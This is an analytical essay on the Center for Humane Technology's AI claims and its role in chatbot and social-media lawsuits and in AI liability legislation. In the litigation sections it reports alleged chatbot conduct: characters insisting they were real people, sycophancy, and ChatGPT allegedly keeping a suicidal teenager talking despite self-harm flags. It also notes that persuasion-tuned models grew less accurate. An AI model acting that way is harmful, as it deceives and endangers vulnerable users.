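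Experiments on persuasion are more relevant. In a study published in *Nature* in 2025, Lin and colleagues had Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the two main candidates in the 2024 presidential election. The chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters toward her by about 4 points on a 100-point scale, which is more than political advertisements usually achieve. That supports Raskin's fear that AI can change votes. But the participants had agreed to have the conversation, and a campaign would first have to get voters to talk to its chatbot.

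Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, in a study that *Science* published the same year. Training a model specifically to persuade, and instructing it well, increased its persuasiveness more than using a larger model or tailoring the message to the person. If that holds, the side with the most computing power is not guaranteed to win. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, which is a good reason to worry about AI in elections, but a different reason from the one Raskin gave.

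### Chemistry and the nine-year-old

Harris argued that AI companies don't know what they are releasing. As an example, he said that language models had "silently taught themselves research-grade chemistry". He said that anyone could try this on ChatGPT, and that the companies had just given over 100 million people the ability to make nerve gas from hardware-store supplies.

The source on CHT's list is *Is GPT-3 all you need for low-data discovery in chemistry?*, by Jablonka and colleagues. The chemists further trained GPT-3, an older model than the one behind ChatGPT, on small sets of chemistry examples. It then predicted the properties of molecules and materials, often as well as specialized models did. The result was surprising, but the chemists had taught the model this task, which did not involve making nerve gas.

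Two days after CHT released the talk as a podcast, Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut posted that ChatGPT "taught itself to do advanced chemistry" and then "made its knowledge available to anyone who asked". He added, "Something is coming. We aren't ready." Judging by the timing and how closely his wording matches the talk's, the claim probably came from the talk, directly or through someone else. Harris and Raskin had also been presenting it in Washington.

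The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Senator Murphy that every sentence of his description of ChatGPT was incorrect. She explained in *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News* (2023) that ChatGPT does not decide to learn anything, and that its training data included plenty of text about chemistry. Murphy answered that he was using shorthand, and accused the critics of trying to bully policymakers away from regulating technology. The critics largely agreed that someone should act on AI, and Mitchell wanted more regulation. Other experts told Gizmodo that claims like Murphy's could distract people from data regulation and transparency.

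A better version of Harris's point is that models do gain expert abilities their developers did not specifically aim for. The physicist Alex Lupsasca had spent considerable time on a difficult calculation about black holes, and in 2025 a new version of ChatGPT completed it in less than half an hour. According to the Harvard Gazette (2026), OpenAI had focused on coding and had not taught the model to work on complex physics problems.

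Raskin's example was theory of mind, the ability to model what someone else is thinking. He said that GPT had reached almost the level of a nine-year-old by November 2022, and that nobody had noticed until the month before the talk. CHT's source was a news report about work by the Stanford psychologist Michal Kosinski, who had given models stories in which a character holds a false belief. In a typical story, a bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and the model has to predict what someone who reads the label expects to find.

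Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, soon found that small changes to the stories made the models fail. If the bag was transparent, for instance, a model could still predict that the person would expect chocolate. Kosinski then designed a harder test, in which a model had to answer eight versions of each story correctly, including versions where the character's belief was true. He reported in *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024) that the November 2022 model solved 20 percent of these tasks and GPT-4 solved 75 percent, about as many as six-year-olds do. Raskin was therefore wrong about the model, though the ability was improving quickly, as he had said.

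People also disagree about whether an age means anything here. A child who passes the test can usually apply the same understanding elsewhere, whereas a model may answer a question correctly in one wording and fail it in another. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes this pattern as persisting even as the systems have improved.

### Whether experts underestimate AI

The talk's claim about forecasting has held up best. Raskin described a 2021 contest in which professional forecasters predicted that AI would solve 52 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems in four years. AI passed 50 percent in less than a year. He concluded that even experts who are used to exponential growth are poor at predicting AI's progress.

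One question can't establish that, and these experts specialized in forecasting, not AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that people often call AI progress fast without saying how fast it has been or whether anyone predicted it. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) is more systematic, scoring 18 months of forecasts. Professional forecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did better but also expected too little. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September.

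Only the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, which makes it harder to dismiss what they say about their technology as marketing.

### The charge of alarmism

Technology journalist Steven Levy, reviewing the talk for *Wired* in March 2023, agreed that companies should be thoughtful about releasing AI but found it "hard to think clearly if it’s presented as the apocalypse". Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* quotes Levy and goes further, naming Harris among the people "whose AI panic is their product". CHT raised $9.5 million in the year it turned to AI, but an organization that sincerely believed in the danger would also have raised money to warn people about it.

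Harris and Raskin would say that Levy misunderstood them, because they told the audience that their subject was what reckless releases would do to society. They said they had not come to talk about the "AGI apocalypse", in which an AI system improves itself and kills everyone, although they considered it a real concern. But they opened with the extinction statistic and returned to it near the end, so it is not surprising that people left thinking about extinction.

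Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, makes a different criticism. In 2021 Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's boasts about its products but calls the products frightening. An example from the talk is "AlphaPersuade", an imagined system that practices persuasion against itself until it can persuade better than any human. Raskin called this "completely possible with today's technology" but offered no evidence that anyone had built it. Mitchell notes that such fear can help the companies, because a technology powerful enough to be terrifying sounds like one that no business should ignore. In 2026 Axios reported that some people took Hubinger's warning for "fear marketing" ahead of Anthropic's sale of shares to the public.

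Vinsel's criticism has weakened somewhat since 2023, because many of the industry's boasts about what AI would be able to do have come true. It still applies to claims about what AI will do to people, where CHT has often assumed that an AI ability will lead to social catastrophe.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, expects the alarm to fade. Its *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and Regulatory Caution* (2023) describes a cycle in which fears of a new technology grow, subside as the public starts using it, and end in ridicule. Many panics have followed this pattern, but we can't judge from past false alarms whether the next fear is justified. Wide use is also weak evidence of safety. According to CHT, wide use is what made social media so hard to fix.

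Reviewers of *The AI Doc* mostly wanted more depth. Tallerico liked the film but objected that people in it promise AI tutors and doctors for everyone without being asked who could afford them. Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* found little new in it and wanted more from Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher who criticizes the industry's politics. Both reviews quote Harris saying that some friends working on AI risk think "their kids won’t see high school". Harris doesn't name the friends or give their reasons, so viewers can't check the claim.

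CHT's defense is that a calm warning doesn't work. Raskin compared the audience's minds to rubber bands that stretch during a talk like theirs and snap back when people go home and read about AI art. Harris said that, before society came to depend on AI, they wanted to give people a "more visceral way" of experiencing how fast it was improving.

That is a good argument for speaking early and vividly, but doing so doesn't require getting the details wrong. AI Impacts had also asked about "extremely bad" long-run outcomes, with human extinction as the example, and 48 percent of respondents gave them at least a 10 percent chance. Raskin cited this result accurately to Lester Holt of NBC that same month. Holt responded to the comparison with the plane by saying "Leave me at the gate!" CHT's web page for the talk still carries Harris's version.

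## Taking the argument to court and to lawmakers

Since 2024 CHT has also helped lawyers sue the makers of chatbots, and it has promoted laws that would make such suits easier to win. Unlike a film, a lawsuit can force a company to hand over its records and pay for harm.

In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued the company behind Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had become attached to chatbots that played fictional characters. She also sued its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which rehired both men in 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal. Tech Policy Press' *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Et Al* dates the suit to October 23. The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* dates it to November, perhaps because her lawyers filed an amended complaint on November 9, a date that Garcia (2025)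 gave in testimony to the Senate.

The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed Garcia's suit. CHT was not a party but advised the lawyers as an expert consultant. Its staff taught the legal team how Character.AI works and researched the app's design and the psychological risks of similar chatbots. They also publicized the suit, arguing that competition between AI companies had produced the dangerous design, and presented the case to policymakers. By June 2025, CHT had counted more than 150 news reports about the case.

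### A chatbot as a defective product

Garcia's lawyers relied heavily on product liability, the legal rule that a maker can be held responsible for harm caused by a defective product. In its strict form, the rule doesn't require the plaintiff to prove that the maker was careless. The alleged defects were design choices. The app did not confirm users' ages and gave them no way to exclude indecent content or report problems. Its characters typed "uhm", and many insisted that they were real people. CHT calls this anthropomorphic design, meaning design that makes a machine seem human, and attributes it to the race to intimacy.

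Suing over a product's design, such as a missing age check, helps a plaintiff get past two defenses because the complaint isn't about anyone's words. The first defense is free speech. American courts have repeatedly refused to hold the makers of books and games liable for what their ideas led someone to do, and they do not generally treat ideas as products. The second is Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. Chatbot companies have a weaker claim to Section 230 than social media companies do, because their own models write the replies.

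Eric Goldman, a law professor, objects to this approach. After a California jury found Meta and Google negligent over the design of their platforms in March 2026, he said in Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed* that plaintiffs who can sue over design "will always do so", leaving Section 230 "essentially eviscerated". That is a serious problem for social media law, since a lawyer can recast almost any complaint about a post as a complaint about the feed that delivered it. His objection matters less in Garcia's case, where the court's order does not discuss Section 230.

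### What the judge decided

The defendants filed motions to dismiss, which ask a court to end a case early because the claims would fail even if the alleged facts were true. Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the motions in *Order* (2025), issued on May 21. She let nearly all the claims go forward, including those for product liability, negligence, failure to warn, deceptive trade practices, unjust enrichment and wrongful death. She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the conduct was directed at Sewell and not at Garcia. Google's parent company, Alphabet, left the case at Garcia's request.

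Google itself remained a defendant. Garcia alleged that the model behind Character.AI began at Google and depended on Google's computing services, which could make Google liable as the maker of a component. She also alleged that Google knew of the dangers from its own research, which could make it liable for assisting Character.AI. According to her complaint, Google had refused to release the founders' earlier chatbot in 2021, citing its safety policies. Harris was probably referring to this when he said that Google considered such a product too risky to offer itself.

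Character.AI argued that its users have a free-speech right to receive what its chatbots produce. Garcia's lawyers replied that the company could not invoke its users' rights, and that the output was not speech because nobody intended to express anything by it. Conway ruled that the company could invoke its users' rights, but she was "not prepared" to hold that the output is speech "at this stage". The company had compared its chatbots to video games, which the First Amendment protects, but it had not explained what makes the two alike. Conway drew on a question that Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised in a 2024 Supreme Court case about whether a human being has made an expressive choice when a company hands a decision to an AI system. She left the company free to argue again later that the output is speech.

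Her ruling on product liability was also limited. She treated Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app, but not where they arise from "ideas or expressions within the app". A missing age check is clearly a matter of design. Human mannerisms are harder to classify, because a chatbot displays them through its words. The Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability* correctly reported that the court had said AI systems can be products, but left out this limit.

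CHT's case study wrongly says that the ruling "pierced the corporate veil", meaning that the court set aside the company's separate legal identity to reach its owners. The founders had argued that a Florida court had no power over them. Garcia's lawyers answered that the founders and the company were in effect the same. Conway said only that some of the allegations "conceivably could support" this theory. She gave the lawyers time to look for evidence and let the founders renew their objection after 90 days.

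CHT also calls the ruling "a significant precedent". Other judges may find it persuasive, but a federal trial court's decision doesn't bind them.

### The objections, and a settlement before trial

The free-speech group FIRE thinks Conway got the First Amendment wrong. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls her analysis "cursory" and points out that courts have barred similar claims against other media for decades, including suits that blamed violent video games for killings. A higher court could well side with FIRE on whether a chatbot's output is speech, since listeners have First Amendment rights too. Garcia's argument about design is safer because it doesn't depend on whether the output is speech.

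Causation would have been difficult to prove. Suicide rarely has a single cause, and Sewell's therapist, who did not know about Character.AI, had diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and suspected social media. Garcia answered that her son's decline followed his use of the app, and that she would have stopped him using it if the company had warned her of the danger. Conway found this enough for the case to continue, reasoning that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". A jury would still have had to decide, with evidence from both sides, whether those conversations caused his death.

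Garcia's case never went to a jury. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for users under 18 in November 2025, and in January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle five cases, including hers, on undisclosed terms. A settlement can compensate a family and spare them a trial, but it doesn't establish that the chatbot caused the death or that anyone was at fault. No appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling, so the questions about speech and products remain open.

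The ban on open-ended chat for minors is the most concrete change to follow the lawsuits. Conway had not ordered it, and the company had reasons for it besides Garcia's case. Other families had sued, the Federal Trade Commission was investigating chatbots used by children, and California had just passed a law on such chatbots. CHT can reasonably say it helped create this pressure, but not that it caused the change.

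### The suits against OpenAI

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. He had first used ChatGPT for homework. His parents say ChatGPT kept the conversation going even as the number of self-harm flags on his account rose tenfold. If they can prove this, it would show that OpenAI's own system had detected the danger, which would be stronger evidence of a foreseeable risk than general research on chatbots.

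In its *Litigation Case Study* on OpenAI, the Center for Humane Technology (CHT) describes itself as expert consultant to the Raines' lawyers "on the launch of the case". CHT gave technical advice and shaped the public message about features such as ChatGPT's memory and its sycophancy (a tendency to flatter and agree with users). In a press release from the Tech Justice Law Project (2025), CHT's policy director, Camille Carlton, blamed companies for "racing to design products that monetize user attention and intimacy".

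The two legal groups behind Garcia's case then filed seven more suits against OpenAI, according to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* litigation page. CHT does not claim a role in those suits in its case study. In February 2026 a judge ordered that the Raines' suit be coordinated with others from around the state as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (California Superior Court, 2026). In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation*, OpenAI calls such cases "tragic and complex" and says it will make its case respectfully.

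### Raskin on the witness stand

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023 under the state's consumer protection law. Investigators had set up Facebook and Instagram profiles posing as underage users and received messages from predators. A state seeking penalties under such a law does not generally have to prove what caused a particular child's illness or death, so it avoids much of the difficulty Garcia faced.

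Raskin testified on February 26, 2026, telling the jury that he could not stop using infinite scroll even though he understood the psychology behind it (Swift, 2026, *'Infinite scroll' inventor tells N.M. Meta jury he fell prey*). New Mexico had called him as a fact witness, who describes his own experience, rather than as an expert, who may offer opinions, so he could not present the core of CHT's argument. In Center for Humane Technology's *Why the Meta Verdicts Are a Big Deal*, he says that Meta's lawyers objected whenever he turned to the effects of incentives and interrupted him every three to four minutes.

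The state also put the argument before the jury through a 2018 presentation that CHT had used to raise money. Meta turned out to have a copy, and the judge admitted it as evidence over the company's objections. Raskin read out its claims about teenagers and democracy. Meta's lawyer tried to show that somebody else had published the idea of infinite scroll a few months before Raskin did. Raskin replied that this would relieve some of his guilt.

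After two days of deliberation in March, the jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. Raskin thought his explanation of infinite scroll had made an impression on the jurors, but there is no way to tell how much it affected the verdict. They also saw much other evidence, including an internal chat from 2020 in which a Meta employee called child safety "an explicit non-goal" for that half of the year.

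Raskin cared less about the money than about what the judge might order next. He pointed out that Meta had reportedly offered a single AI researcher about $300 million. He wanted courts to delay each page of an offending app by a tenth or a fifth of a second, which he expected would reduce use, and to shorten the delay as the company's record improved. Harris wanted video autoplay to be off by default.

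Judge Bryan Biedscheid, who compared the harm to children with pollution from a factory, ruled on August 6. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that he added $567 million and ordered warnings, restrictions on AI chatbots and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18. The limit is about three hours a day, so by itself it affects only heavy users.

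The order covers only New Mexico and sets no deadline. To comply, Meta must also know which users are children, but federal privacy law restricts what it can ask of those under 13. Meta says it will appeal. Its expert, Justin McCrary of Columbia Law School, already spent much of a day in May arguing that the state's evidence on teenagers' mental health was flawed (Dinzeo and Swift, 2026, *Meta expert disputes New Mexico testimony on social media mental health causation*).

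### From a principle to a bill

CHT's proposals for AI as a whole are in a report from April 2026. A summary, Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Roadmap*, sets out seven principles:

1. Companies should build AI safely and transparently, with rigorous testing and independent oversight.
2. AI companies owe the public a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to others.
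3. Design should put human well-being first, with special protections for children against human-like AI.
4. AI should not automate away meaningful work, and companies should invest some of their gains in retraining.
5. Innovation should not cost people their rights, including control over their data and likeness.
6. Countries should agree on limits to AI, so that the fear of a rival no longer justifies recklessness.
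7. The public should share in decisions about AI, and in its benefits.

The duty of care is the easiest idea to bring into law because courts already use it. CHT had worked on it since 2024, when it published *A Framework for Incentivizing Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development and Use*. CHT argues there that customers can't judge the risks of an AI system, because the technology is complex and developers disclose little about it. It concludes that developers should bear most of the cost when a risky system does harm, which would also give them a financial reason to invest in safety.

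The Center for Humane Technology's *AI Legislative Guide* asks legislators to declare that AI is a product and to require developers to protect both customers and the wider public from foreseeable risks. If a companion app had no age check, a court applying a duty of care would ask whether a reasonable developer would have included one. Under strict product liability, the court would ask whether the app was unreasonably dangerous without one, however careful the developer had been.

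The guide says that the AI industry lacks binding mechanisms such as product liability. Conway's ruling makes that an overstatement. She applied existing Florida law and found that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control. But a judge in another state could decide differently, and a statute would remove some of that uncertainty.

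The federal *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, sponsored by Durbin and Hawley, would do much of what CHT wants. It would classify AI systems as products and allow individuals, groups of victims, state attorneys general and the US attorney general to sue developers in federal court. They could sue over a defective design, a failure to warn, a broken express warranty or an unreasonably dangerous product. A company that deploys someone else's system could also be liable if it substantially modified or deliberately misused the system. The bill doesn't tell developers which precautions to take.

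Under such a law, Garcia would not have had to argue that Character.AI was a product. She would still have had to prove a defect and its connection to her son's death. The company could also have invoked the First Amendment, which Congress can't override with an ordinary statute.

In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman worries that suits like Garcia's could lead to plaintiffs' lawyers who "overrun and extinguish the AI industry". The settlements so far have not come close to doing that, though a national right to sue would bring many more cases. CHT answers that people already bear the cost of AI's harms, and that liability would shift that cost to the companies best able to prevent them.

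### How much of the legislation is CHT's

The senators introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 with 12 named endorsers, including both legal groups that had sued for Garcia, but not CHT. In *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable*, CHT "commends" the senators and looks forward to "working further" with them. This suggests some contact, but the evidence doesn't show that CHT wrote or initiated the bill. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* tracker lists the bill only as introduced, the first step in Congress.

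California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, has a clearer, though indirect, connection to CHT's work. Senator Steve Padilla wrote the bill without an outside sponsor. *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), the July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists five supporting organizations, but not CHT. However, Padilla cites the death of a Florida teenager in arguing for the bill, and his office says that Garcia testified for it at multiple hearings. CHT had helped with Garcia's case, which helped to pass the law, though she might have been just as effective without CHT.

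As it stood in July, the bill would have barred chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, a technique Harris had long compared to a slot machine. It would also have required outside audits. Trade groups objected that it covered general-purpose chatbots as well as companion chatbots, and that it would let people sue over trivial failures, such as a late reminder that the chatbot is not human. The committee answered that people form intense attachments to general-purpose chatbots too.

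Legislators then dropped the ban on unpredictable rewards and the audits. Tech Oversight withdrew its support in September, warning that the amended bill would give parents "a false sense of protection" (*SB 243*, 2025). The bill passed the Assembly 59 to 1 and the Senate 33 to 3, and became law on October 13 (LegiScan, *CA SB243*, 2025). It requires companies to keep chatbots from exposing minors to sexual content and to remind minors that they are talking to a machine.

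CHT claims a wider influence. Its case study on Character.AI says seven states introduced chatbot bills in 2025, and that these reflect "shifting narratives" driven by cases like Garcia's. This explanation is plausible, but it credits publicity around several lawsuits, not CHT alone.

The evidence for the 2024 framework's influence is weaker. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, described the framework in *Legislators have filed AI 'duty of care' liability bills in 10 states* (2025), where it counted 11 such bills by March 2025. The framework's appearance in the same article as the bills doesn't mean that any legislator copied from it. In *Policy in Action*, the Center for Humane Technology lists mentions by others and says it is still promoting the framework ahead of future legislative sessions.

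California has continued to legislate without waiting for Congress. One follow-up to SB 243, also without an outside sponsor, would tighten that law's rules on sexual material and minors, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The Office of Assemblymember Wicks (2026) reported in April that a stronger set of bills was advancing. These bills would restrict advertising and the use of children's data, let people sue, and have the state's attorney general develop standards for audits.
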